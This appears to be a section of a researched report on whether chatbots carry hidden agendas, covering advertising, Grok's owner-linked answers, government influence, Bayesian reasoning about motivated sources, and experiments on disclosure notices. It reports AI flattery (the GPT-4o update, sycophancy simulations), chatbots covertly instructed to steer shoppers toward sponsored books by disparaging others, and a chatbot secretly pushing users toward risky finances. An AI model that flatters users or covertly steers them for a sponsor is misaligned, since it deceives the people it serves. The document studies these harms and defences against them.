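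If OpenAI keeps to these rules, advertisers' agendas affect the ads next to an answer but not the answer itself, much as in a newspaper. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* points out that without access to the training process, nobody outside the company can tell whether it has subtly adjusted answers to favour a product. There appears to be no documented case of an advertiser paying to influence ChatGPT's answers. However, OpenAI now earns more when people ask about things they might buy, which wasn't true a year earlier.

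Other companies have made different choices about advertising. Microsoft has shown ads in its chatbot since 2023, and Google includes them in the AI-written answers in its search engine. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant to choose which ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads. People's beliefs about whether chatbots have something to sell may therefore be right for some products and wrong for others.

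Makers also want users to come back, with or without ads. The closest thing to a documented case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and that this had probably weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check. The company treated this as a mistake, and there is no evidence that it was trying to keep people chatting longer. MediaPost's *Ads Are Coming To, Well, Me With Strict Guardrails, Search-Like Format* reports that OpenAI's advertising principles rule out designing ChatGPT to maximise engagement. Still, the episode shows that a model can start telling people what they want to hear because its maker trained it on what they liked.

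### Grok and its owner

The clearest cases of political interference involve Grok. In May 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X, Musk's social network. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The company then began publishing the instructions.

In July 2025, after another change, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed instructions that included one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Nobody has shown that xAI wanted these particular answers. A few sentences of hidden text can greatly change what millions of people read, even when the result embarrasses the people who wrote it.

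Grok 4, released the same week, sometimes looked up its owner's opinions. When the programmer Simon Willison asked it which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. Willison found no instruction telling it to do so. xAI explained that the model had reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinion of its own, so it looked for what xAI or Musk might have said. In this case, the lack of an opinion made the model's answer less independent of its owner.

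The Decoder suspects a more deliberate intervention in 2026. In the Washington Post's test, Grok often gave left-leaning answers, but on transgender rights it took an exclusively right-leaning position that matched Musk's. The match is some evidence of intervention, but a single answer could match his view for other reasons.

### Governments

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires the language models federal agencies buy to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Companies that want government contracts therefore have a financial reason to care how the administration defines neutrality. Democrats feared that the order would push chatbots to the right. The Washington Post's results eleven months later showed little sign of this, although the models might have leaned further left without the order. Brookings' *Is the politicization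 of generative AI inevitable?* accepts that chatbots have tended to be liberal, but warns that making them more conservative to please officials would also damage trust.

China provides a clearer case of government influence. Its rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require content to uphold "core socialist values". When DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, it refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Yet Americans rated DeepSeek's models as close to neutral on American politics the same year. An American who tested the chatbot on gun control and school vouchers would have had no reason to suspect that it followed a government's line on other topics.

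Governments can also try to influence chatbots through the material chatbots draw on. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, such as the claim that Ukraine had damaged a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots did surprisingly well. But The Star reports that all four chatbots in Forum AI's study routinely relied on foreign state-owned media, so a chatbot that rejects well-known falsehoods may still use the outlets that spread them.

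### Where the belief is roughly right

Much of what people ask chatbots gives nobody a reason to slant the answer. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 42 percent of adults said they used chatbots to search for information and 38 percent of workers used them for tasks at work. Nobody gains from a slanted answer when someone wants to convert a recipe to metric units or find the mistake in a spreadsheet formula. The maker's wish to keep users even favors a correct answer, because people can see whether the formula works and may go elsewhere if it doesn't. For such requests, the belief that a chatbot has no agenda is roughly right, though the answer can still be wrong.

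The belief that chatbots are neutral is partly right for general political questions. In most products, no candidate or campaign appears to have paid for the answer, unlike with a campaign leaflet. A model like Gemini, which presented both sides 93 percent of the time, is probably less partisan than many columnists and most campaign workers, although none of these tests had people answer the same questions. Users can also ask for balance. Westwood and colleagues found that instructing models to be neutral made their answers seem less slanted, especially to Republicans. But someone who takes ChatGPT's first short answer on the death penalty as impartial is probably mistaken, even if nobody at OpenAI intended the slant.

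A chatbot that gives two sides to every question can mislead people when the evidence or ordinary morality clearly favours one side. In February 2024, Gemini gave no verdict on whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had done more harm to society, and Google quickly fixed the answer.

Neutrality is harder to judge in shopping, because it depends on the chatbot. The maker of a chatbot without ads has little reason to favor one brand of kettle, although the chatbot's sources may include marketing. Free users of ChatGPT have to rely on OpenAI's promise that the ad box doesn't affect the answer. A shop's own chatbot is there to sell the shop's goods.

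The belief that chatbots are neutral is most clearly wrong when an interested party has deployed the chatbot. If the quarry resident asks a general-purpose chatbot about dust, the answer may be inaccurate or slightly slanted, but the quarry company probably didn't influence it. But the company wrote the instructions for the assistant on its own website, and the company wants her vote. Both chatbots may run on the same model and reply in the same calm tone.

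## How much a reasonable listener should discount a source with a motive

A resident who is wary of the quarry company's own assistant but relaxes with a general-purpose chatbot is being sensible. She can reasonably lower her guard when a source really has nothing to gain. She makes a mistake if she overestimates or underestimates the chance that it has a motive. A good correction makes her estimate more accurate, which sometimes means making her less suspicious.

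### The chance of a motive

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief given evidence, gives the size of the discount. Suppose a source supports the claim that dust from the pit will stay below the legal limit. Let m be the probability that the source would argue for this claim whether or not it is true. Otherwise the source reports what it has found, in which case it supports the claim with probability h if the claim is true and f if it is false. The gap between h and f reflects competence, since a source that knows nothing about dust would support the claim equally often either way.

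If the claim is true, the chance of hearing support is m + (1 − m)h, because an advocate always supports it and an honest source does so with probability h. If the claim is false, the chance is m + (1 − m)f. The resident should multiply her odds (the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false) by the ratio of the two:

[m + (1 − m)h] / [m + (1 − m)f]

Suppose h is 0.8, f is 0.2 and the resident starts out undecided, with odds of 1. If m is 0.5, the source's support multiplies her odds by (0.5 + 0.4) / (0.5 + 0.1) = 1.5, which raises her probability from 50 to 60 percent.

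| Chance of a motive (m) | Odds multiplied by | Belief after hearing support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 52% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |

If half of all such sources are advocates but the listener assumes that only a tenth are, she ends up about 75 percent confident when the evidence warrants 60. If a warning led her to assume that nine-tenths are advocates, she would end up at 52 percent, which is too low.

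Even if she is certain that a source would always argue for the quarry, she should ignore its support and stay at 50 percent, because that support gives her no reason to believe the opposite. But if the company's assistant says that dust will exceed the limit, she needn't discount that at all, because a source that always argued for the quarry would never say it. Her belief that dust will stay below the limit then falls to 20 percent, just as it would if a neutral source had told her. This fits the experiment in which a criminal who argued for stronger courts was about as persuasive as a prosecutor.

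A second supporting answer from the same source adds little evidence. Suppose she asks the chatbot for another, independent reason and it supports the claim again. If she treats the two answers as independent evidence, she multiplies her odds by 1.5 twice and reaches 69 percent. But an advocate would have supported the claim both times, so she should multiply her original odds by (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8²) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2²) = 1.58, which gives 61 percent. Chatbots that make more claims tend to persuade people more, but extra claims from one source with a possible motive may not deserve much extra belief.

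### True facts, chosen by an advocate

An advocate can mislead without saying anything false. Suppose researchers have published ten equally strong findings on whether quarry dust is safe, five on each side, and the company's assistant presents only the five that favour the quarry. If each of these doubles the odds that the dust is safe, a trusting resident who starts at 50 percent multiplies her odds by 2⁵ = 32 and becomes 97 percent sure. The other five would have halved her odds five times, bringing her back to 50 percent.

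Checking each fact doesn't help. The resident looks up the five findings, sees that all are genuine, and has even less reason to doubt her conclusion. She never checks the five that would change her mind, because she doesn't know about them. Nearly all of the chatbot's claims in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment were accurate, but that is only partly reassuring because the chatbot always argued for one side.

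*Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) models a listener like this mathematically. She carefully weighs every item she sees but ignores how advocates chose them. Her conclusion would be exactly right if the choice of items had nothing to do with what they showed. A listener who understood the situation correctly would also consider how likely the advocates were to disclose or withhold each item.

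How much she should believe therefore depends on what she knows about the selection. Suppose each finding has a two in three chance of favouring the quarry if the claim about dust is true, and a one in three chance if it is false. She sees the same five favourable findings in every row of the table.

| What she knows about the selection | Warranted belief |
|---|---|
| These are all the findings there are | 97% |
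| The advocate chose the best five of ten | 81% |
| The advocate showed every favourable finding out of ten | 50% |
| The advocate chose the best five of thirty | 50% |

In the second row, the advocate had room for only five findings, so some of the hidden ones may be favourable too. An advocate with ten findings to choose from could find five favourable ones 92 percent of the time if the claim is true and 21 percent of the time if it is false, so five favourable findings are still decent evidence for the claim. With thirty to choose from, an advocate could almost always find five, even for a false claim.

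This reasoning requires the listener to think about what the speaker could have said instead. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) used simulations to compare listeners who did this with credulous ones. In its example, a researcher funded by a drug company truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. Credulous listeners learned quickly from cooperative speakers, but persuasive speakers easily misled them. Vigilant listeners got closer to the truth even when the speaker only wanted to persuade them, but they learned more slowly, which is a disadvantage when the speaker is honest.

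A weak case from an advocate can count against the claim. If the company's assistant could show every favourable finding out of ten but shows only three, the resident can infer that the other seven were unfavourable, and her belief should fall to about 6 percent. According to *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021), weak evidence should backfire like this only when listeners expect the speaker to try to persuade them with the strongest evidence available. In an experiment, this explanation fitted people's judgements better than the alternatives did. A user who thinks a chatbot is only trying to inform her would take the three findings at face value.

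*The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* (2026) extends the idea to speakers who may lie. A listener who knows what a speaker would say in each situation can rule out the situations in which the speaker would have said something else. Suppose the company would claim that a similar pit met the dust limit as long as the pit broke it on fewer than five days a year, because residents would notice anything worse. The resident can then infer from the claim that the pit was over the limit on at most four days. She needs a good idea of the company's aims and of what it could get away with, but she doesn't need a track record.

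A listener who knows that an advocate selected the evidence still lacks the information the advocate left out. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated conversations with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tells users what they want to hear. Each conversation lasted up to 100 rounds. In each round, the user stated an opinion and the chatbot reported one of two new pieces of evidence. An impartial chatbot chose at random, while a sycophantic one chose whichever piece better supported the opinion the user had just stated.

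The more often the chatbot chose evidence to please users who thought it impartial, the more likely they were to become 99 percent sure of a falsehood, even when all the evidence was true. Users who reasoned perfectly and knew the chatbot might be sycophantic became this sure of a falsehood much less often, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot. Selected true evidence misled these informed users more than invented evidence did, which Chandra and colleagues attribute to selection being harder to detect. The informed users reasoned correctly from worse evidence, and real people probably wouldn't do better with it.

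### Whether people discount motives in this way

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. They think a speaker's self-interest or dishonesty is a bigger danger than incompetence, because other people are mistaken no more often than we are. This reasoning doesn't carry over to chatbots, which can make mistakes that few people would. Trust should also depend on the situation. An expert on Japanese prints, for example, deserves less trust when she has one to sell.

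Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust, but not with blind trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust one another not to collide but still keep track of the people around them, and pay more attention when someone seems absent-minded or aggressive. Friestad and Wright, by contrast, hold that people's knowledge of persuasion is usually inactive until something triggers it. Sperber and colleagues object to this kind of theory, arguing that people who weren't already vigilant couldn't recognise when to become so. But they accept that precise judgements of trust take effort and that people often rely on general impressions instead. A chatbot's steady, helpful manner could easily make a good impression.

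Some experiments have tested whether people combine source and argument roughly as Bayes' theorem requires. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, had 97 sixth-form students read short dialogues. In one, Dave tells Jimmy that a drug is safe because he read, in either the journal *Science* or a junk email, that one experiment, or fifty, found no side effects. The students thought Jimmy should be more convinced by more experiments and by the better source, and having both raised their ratings by more than the sum of the separate effects. Bayes' theorem predicts this, because doubt about a source weakens a strong argument more than a weak one.

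In a second experiment, 120 undergraduates rated how strongly they believed that an energy drink would raise their energy levels, before and after reading an argument from a consumer watchdog or a junk email. The watchdog changed their beliefs significantly more than the junk email did only when the argument was of middling quality. Hahn and colleagues consider this also compatible with Bayes' theorem, because a good source adds less to an argument that is already strong. But a theory is hard to refute if it allows the source to matter either more or less as arguments improve. The sender of a junk email may also be ignorant, not just self-interested, so these experiments test the effect of reliability in general rather than motive.

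Karabelnicoff and Madsen tested a similar Bayesian model on people's judgements about workplace emails. Its predictions, which used ratings from a separate pilot group, accounted for about 86 percent of the variation in people's final judgements, whether or not the email said that ChatGPT had edited it.

*A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* (Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, 2024) describes a speaker who cares partly about the listener's gain, with weight λ, and partly about his own, with weight 1 − λ. Suppose a credit card would cost you $40 in fees and earn the person recommending it a $100 bonus. Someone who cares about you both equally values the outcome at 0.5 × (−40) + 0.5 × 100 = 30 and recommends the card. Someone who gives your interests a weight of 0.8 values it at 0.8 × (−40) + 0.2 × 100 = −12 and doesn't. A reasonable listener should therefore discount a recommendation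 more as the bonus grows, but less when it comes from someone who cares about her.

*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) reports two experiments. In the first, 626 Americans imagined a stranger, neighbour, close friend or romantic partner who would earn a bonus of $0 to $1,000 for recommending a card. Other scenarios involved estate agents and doctors. People thought less of the card when the bonus was larger, but the bonus mattered less when they thought the adviser cared about them. A simpler rule, which subtracts the adviser's incentive from the adviser's goodwill, explained people's answers about as well as the paper's rational model.

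The second experiment, with 555 people, gave the listener a stake in the adviser's reward. In the credit card scenario, for example, the two split the bonus. A larger bonus was therefore a reason to trust the recommendation more, and people did trust it more, whereas under the simple rule they would have trusted it less. So people can take into account whether an adviser's incentive conflicts with their own interests, rather than reacting only to its presence. However, the researchers had explained the arrangement and left out 83 people who misunderstood it.

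These results show that people discount a source's claims, as they should, when someone tells them about its incentive. We can't tell whether they discount by the right amount, because an imaginary credit card has no actual quality to compare with their judgments. A chatbot user also has a harder task, since she has to think of the possible motive herself and estimate how likely it is.

### Why less persuasion is not always better

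A warning that halves a chatbot's influence also halves what people learn from it when it is right. So a better measure of a warning's success is discernment, which is how much more sound messages move a person than misleading ones do. The figures in this example are invented and given in points of attitude change.

| | Sound message | Misleading message | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 10 | 10 | 0 |
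| Blanket warning | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Well-aimed warning | 9 | 3 | 6 |

The blanket warning makes people harder to persuade without making them better judges. Whether it helps depends on how often the chatbot misleads them. If 90 conversations in 100 are sound, the warning prevents 90 × 5 = 450 points of movement towards the truth and 10 × 5 = 50 points away from it. If most conversations are misleading, it prevents more movement away from the truth than towards it.

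DiGiuseppe and Robison's partisan warning made a chatbot less persuasive when it was correcting economic misconceptions. Participants may still have been reasonable to discount what it said, because they couldn't tell in advance that it was right, and anyone who sensibly discounts a slanted source will sometimes discount a true statement. A fair judgment of the discount has to consider many messages from the same kind of source, including misleading ones.

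*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI models respond to helpful and harmful advice. Six models worked on tasks such as choosing the best of several online listings without falling for a scam. They succeeded about 70 percent of the time without advice. Harmful advice lowered their success rate by about 41 points, and helpful advice raised it by about 20. A model that ignored all advice would have avoided the loss but also missed the gain.

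The researchers also had the models rate the suggested actions. These ratings distinguished helpful from harmful advice fairly well, but the models often followed the harmful advice anyway. The researchers then built a filter that used the ratings to estimate how far to trust the adviser. With the filter, models given harmful advice succeeded about as often as they did without advice, and models given helpful advice kept most of its benefit.

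Most persuasion experiments with people can't measure discernment, because the question has no agreed answer or the chatbot argues only for the true one. Two of the exceptions had different results. In Jones and colleagues' study, students who got no feedback showed some discernment, accepting the chatbot's true answers 33 percentage points more often than its false ones. In Greubel and colleagues' investment experiment, people showed none, since bad advice moved them at least as much as good advice.

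## Which disclosures change how people weigh a chatbot's answer

The quarry resident could learn from a notice on a chatbot that she is talking to an AI, that AI can mislead her, who pays for the chatbot, what it is instructed to achieve, or which tactic it is using in the reply she is reading. She might consult both a general-purpose chatbot and the quarry company's own assistant.

| What the notice reveals | Example | Where it would appear |
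|---|---|---|
| It is an AI | "You are talking to an AI" | On both chatbots |
| AI can mislead | "AI can make mistakes" | On both chatbots |
| Who pays | "Paid for by the quarry company" | On the company's assistant |
| Its goal | "Instructed to win your vote for the pit" | On the company's assistant |
| Its current tactic | "This reply plays on fear of losing jobs" | On some replies only |

The first two notices are true of every chatbot, so they give her no reason to trust one less than another. They could still improve her discernment, which is how much more sound messages persuade her than misleading ones, by making her check arguments more carefully. The other three notices apply only to particular chatbots or replies, so they could help her discount the ones that deserve less trust. But most experiments have measured only whether a notice makes people harder to persuade.

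### Notices that fit every chatbot

Telling people they are talking to an AI doesn't make a chatbot less persuasive if they already know. An AI label can matter more on text that readers would otherwise assume a person wrote, but it doesn't necessarily help them. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 American adults four social media posts from the CDC, the country's main public health agency, on subjects such as melanoma and the safe use of antibiotics. The posts were real and, as far as the researchers knew, written by people. When a label disclosed AI involvement from the start, readers found the posts less credible and retained 17 percent less of the information.

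The label therefore made people learn less from sound advice. It would have improved discernment only if it reduced the influence of misleading posts even more, and the experiment didn't include any. Omitting the label also carried a risk for the CDC, because people who learned of the supposed AI involvement only afterwards lost more trust in the agency than people who saw the label from the start.

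General warnings that AI can mislead have had mixed results. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with a total of 1,223 Americans. In the first, some participants read a passage explaining that AI tools pick up human biases and sometimes make things up. They then read a one-sided article, credited to ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. The passage lowered their trust in AI-generated information, but the article influenced their reasoning about as much as it influenced that of participants who hadn't read the passage. ChatGPT's disclaimer that it "can make mistakes" reduced neither trust nor the article's influence.

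In the second experiment, the researchers used a longer passage, which also warned that people with a hidden agenda can have AI write misleading arguments. Trust fell again, but the article's influence fell only slightly, and the drop was not statistically significant (*d* = 0.25, p = 0.07). A correction after the article did reduce its influence (*d* = 0.36). It told readers that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and listed common objections to the theory. The article had no detectable influence on people who got both the passage and the correction. The researchers suggest that people who had only read the passage were more sceptical of AI but knew too little economics to find the article's flaws.

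Lowering trust in AI without reducing the influence of a misleading article is close to the worst result for discernment, because people may then reject accurate answers and are little better protected from bad ones. Orchinik and Rand's general warning did roughly the opposite. It made chatbots less persuasive and barely changed trust in AI. The warning described an intent to persuade, and people read it before a conversation in which they could object.

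Teaching people how chatbots work takes longer than showing them a notice. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 141 Americans played the part of a language model in training. They predicted the next word, imitated sample answers and picked the replies that a scoring system would rate highest. Another 133 people watched a video on the history of AI. An AI then asked each participant to give to a children's charity, asked for money without naming any cause, or recommended a "featured" hotel.

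The training reduced the odds that people went along with the AI by 42 percent (95% confidence interval 4 to 65). Compliance fell in each of the three situations, including the appeal for charity, so much of the effect looks like general resistance. Among those who paid, however, trained people gave more to the charity than untrained people ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the AI without a cause ($43.18 against $60.82). That may be a sign of discernment, but each situation had only about 90 people, and many of them paid nothing.

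### Saying who pays

The best evidence on disclosing a sponsor comes from a shopping experiment. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. A computer had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading language models.

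| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Participants who noticed bias named the books they thought the chatbot was promoting, and their detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22.3 percent reported any steering when the chatbot promoted books openly, and 14.6 percent did when it had instructions to hide the promotion. Those who noticed usually named the right books.

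Since one book in five was sponsored, people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. The persuading chatbot raised that figure by 41 points. The warning and labels lowered it by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. But the researchers had planned for groups only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points, and the labelled group took part a few weeks after the unlabelled one. Judging by the margins of error, the true reduction could be anything from zero to about 12 points. Even 12 points would be less than a third of the chatbot's effect, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's intent card removed about half of the effect in their study.

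The label may have done less than the intent card because it marked the product rather than the argument. Salvi and his colleagues suggest that people saw the word "Sponsored" without connecting it to the reasons the chatbot was giving them. Much of the persuasion also came from how the chatbot described the books without a label. It attached caveats and warnings to these 55 percentage points more often than to the sponsored books, and often described them perfunctorily. Of eleven tactics the researchers counted, this use of caveats was most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book. People can't tell from a label on one book that the chatbot is disparaging another. In some conversations, the chatbot presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

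The choice of book also mattered little, since a sponsored book was on average as good as any other and roughly two-thirds of participants later gave up their book for a dollar. Low stakes can make people ignore a warning, but they can't fully explain the result, because the intent card worked on policies that were only moderately important to participants. Shoppers comparing unfamiliar books also have little to go on except what the chatbot tells them, whereas people usually already have some view of a policy. The investors in Greubel and colleagues' experiment were in a similar position to the shoppers, and disclosing the bank's interest didn't protect them either.

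At the end, the researchers explained the whole experiment, identified the sponsored books and gave people another chance to take the dollar instead of their book. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three groups with a persuading chatbot. This included the group that had seen labels throughout, so people learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

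To hide their sales pitch, the chatbots toned it down, and the share of people who chose a sponsored book dropped by 20 percentage points. An advertiser who cares only about sales would do better with an open, labeled pitch than a hidden one, at least with these models and instructions.

This experiment can't measure discernment, because no book was a wrong choice. A better test would have the chatbot promote a product that suits the shopper in half the conversations and one that doesn't in the rest.

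### Saying what the chatbot is for

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's intent card must have worked by revealing the chatbot's instructions, since even people who saw no card knew that a campaign was behind the chatbot. Its effect therefore doesn't support naming sponsors.

Together with the book and investment experiments, this suggests that people respond more to being told how the chatbot is meant to influence them than to being told who benefits. No published experiment appears to have compared the two directly, for instance by telling one group only that "the quarry company pays for this chatbot" and another only that "this chatbot will argue for the quarry".

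*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* also reports that the card worked about equally well whether people initially supported or opposed the policy. It reduced approval of the campaign's methods and increased support for penalizing the campaign. A campaign that discloses its chatbot's purpose therefore loses both persuasive power and goodwill, which gives it a strong reason to use vague wording.

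It is unclear whether the card made people more discerning, because the chatbot always argued a mostly accurate but one-sided case. People may have rightly resisted the one-sidedness, or they may have rejected true and relevant facts. To find out, researchers would have to show the same card to people whose chatbot gives a fair account and to people whose chatbot misleads them.

### Alerts during the conversation

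A notice shown before a chat can't identify the tactics a chatbot will use in later replies. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built an interface that flags manipulative replies as they arrive. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warns that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, any reply that uses a manipulative tactic has a small tag reading "emotional", "cognitive" or "social". Clicking on the reply highlights the relevant phrase and shows the name of the tactic (such as flattery or an appeal to authority), how it may affect the reader and the hidden incentive behind it.

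The researchers tested the interface on 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for advice on a subject such as managing money. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful view, for instance towards taking big financial risks. On a 100-point scale, people moved 15.3 points towards that view without the interface's alerts and 3.3 points with them.

This is a larger proportional drop than any notice produced in the earlier experiments, and it may understate the effect. Participants chose from topics they had first rated low, and some of those ratings would have risen the second time without any persuasion, which would account for part of the 3.3 points. On the other hand, repeated alerts about manipulation could exaggerate the effect by making it obvious which answer participants are expected to give.

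The alerts lowered people's belief in the chatbot's good intentions from 5.0 to 3.5 out of 7, and lowered their ratings of its ability by less. Yet people seldom confronted it about its motives. They challenged its arguments about six times as often, and in 40 percent of their messages they offered no resistance.

Every participant talked to a chatbot with a harmful goal, so more resistance always counted in the alerts' favor. But good advice can use the same tactics that the alerts flag. A chatbot that correctly cites doctors on the safety of a vaccine is appealing to authority, and one that praises a smoker for a week without cigarettes could be seen as flattering them. If alerts made people resist these replies just as strongly, they would reduce persuasion by 78 percent without helping people tell good advice from bad.

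There is some hope, because the alerts specified which sentence had a problem and what the problem was. General trust in AI assistants fell in both groups by the end of the study, and on three of four questions it fell about as much with the alerts as without them. The belief that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had seen the alerts. But the interface combined tags, explanations, a summary and the disclosure of incentives, so the experiment can't show which of these protected people.

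### How disclosure can backfire

Research on human advisers suggests that disclosure may help less in practice than in these experiments. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. Students saw jars of coins briefly from about three feet away and were paid more for guessing their value accurately. Other students examined each jar closely and advised them. Some advisers were paid more when the student they advised guessed too high.

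Cain reports, in a dissertation of the same title, that the jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers suggested values $3.32 above their own private estimates when guessers didn't know about the conflict of interest, and more than $7 above when a note disclosed it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah report in *The Limits of Transparency* (2011) that guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for this, so they earned less with the disclosure than without it, and the advisers earned more.

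Loewenstein and colleagues offer two explanations. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate to compensate. The adviser may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, and in a follow-up study people judged biased advice less unethical when a disclosure came first.

The chatbots in the book experiment used much the same tactics with labels as without. But a company that had to display an intent card might change its chatbot's instructions and tell it to push harder. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr held the instructions constant, as a clean experiment requires, so a legal duty to disclose could have a smaller effect than they measured.

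A listener who knows about a motive also doesn't learn from it what to believe instead. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States, after seeing a suggested figure 50 percent above or below the truth. Some were warned that whoever suggested the figure was trying to push their answer up, or down. The suggestion still pulled their answers towards it, and the warnings had no significant effect. If the quarry company's assistant gives the resident a figure for dust, she may adjust it up or down but still start from it.

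Disclosure can pressure people to follow advice they distrust. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) paired strangers at a research truck in Pittsburgh and had one advise the other on which of two lotteries to enter. In a pilot test, 98 percent of people had preferred the same lottery. Some advisers got a prize only if their partner chose the worse one. Of the people advised to choose the worse lottery, 53 percent did so when the adviser didn't disclose this incentive, and 81 percent did when the adviser disclosed it. People told of the incentive trusted the advice less, but they felt more uncomfortable turning it down and more obliged to help the adviser. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) describes a related worry that refusing the advice will look like an accusation.

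Neither pressure should be strong with a chatbot, because it has no prize to lose and doesn't take offence. The lottery experiments also found that the pressure eased when people could decide in private, change their minds later or learn of the conflict from someone other than the adviser. A person using a chatbot at home can already decide in private and change their mind later. The third condition is a reason for the app to display the notice instead of leaving the chatbot to mention its sponsor in conversation.

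The way experimenters disclose a motive may also exaggerate the benefit of disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in laboratory studies that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. The two most effective chatbot notices came close to doing this. The intent card revealed that the chatbot had orders to hide its goal, and the live alerts pointed out manipulation as it happened. A notice such as "This assistant is a service of the quarry company" would be more typical of real life and probably less effective.

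A second opinion can help people use a disclosure. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people took a single piece of advice from someone with a conflict of interest more or less at face value, but gave it less weight when they also had advice from someone without one. This worked only when people got both pieces of advice at the same time, they knew which adviser had the conflict, and that adviser's bias was obvious. A chatbot user can get a second answer in seconds, but she would first need to know which chatbot has no conflict of interest.

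Deck and Tracy studied coin-jar advisers who had a reputation to protect in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, and concluded that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But a reputation suffers only if clients can tell that the advice was bad, and fewer than a quarter of the shoppers who used an unlabelled persuading chatbot noticed that it was steering them.

Finally, people get used to warnings. Smith and colleagues cite research showing that computer security alerts lose their effect with repetition, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that intent cards could too. None of the chatbot experiments tested this. A notice that appears in every chat is the easiest to ignore, because people learn nothing new from it. That is another reason to reserve strong notices for chatbots that serve an interested party.

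### What the law requires

Telling people that a chatbot is an AI affects how they weigh its answers less than other disclosures do, but it is the disclosure the law currently requires most firmly. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make sure that people learn they are dealing with an AI system, at the latest when they first interact with it, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment recognised the chatbot without a label, so a provider could argue that such a chatbot needs no notice. Article 50 doesn't require anyone to state who is paying for a chatbot or what it has been instructed to achieve.

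Since February 2025, another part of the Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover a chatbot that tricks people into ruinous investments, but it is unlikely to cover one that gives voters accurate facts supporting only one side.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr see a better model in Regulation 2024/900, the EU's law on political advertising. It requires political advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsor. Advertisers who use personal data to decide who sees an advertisement must also explain their main criteria and the logic behind them. The regulation doesn't govern chatbots. If lawmakers extended it to them, naming the sponsor alone might achieve little. The duty to explain targeting is closer to what worked, and the equivalent for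 a chatbot would be a plain statement of its instructions.

In the United States, the rules on disclosing that a chatbot is a bot come mainly from the states. California's 2018 bot law forbids using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote. Clearly stating that it is a bot is enough to comply, so the quarry company could satisfy this law with the label that made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

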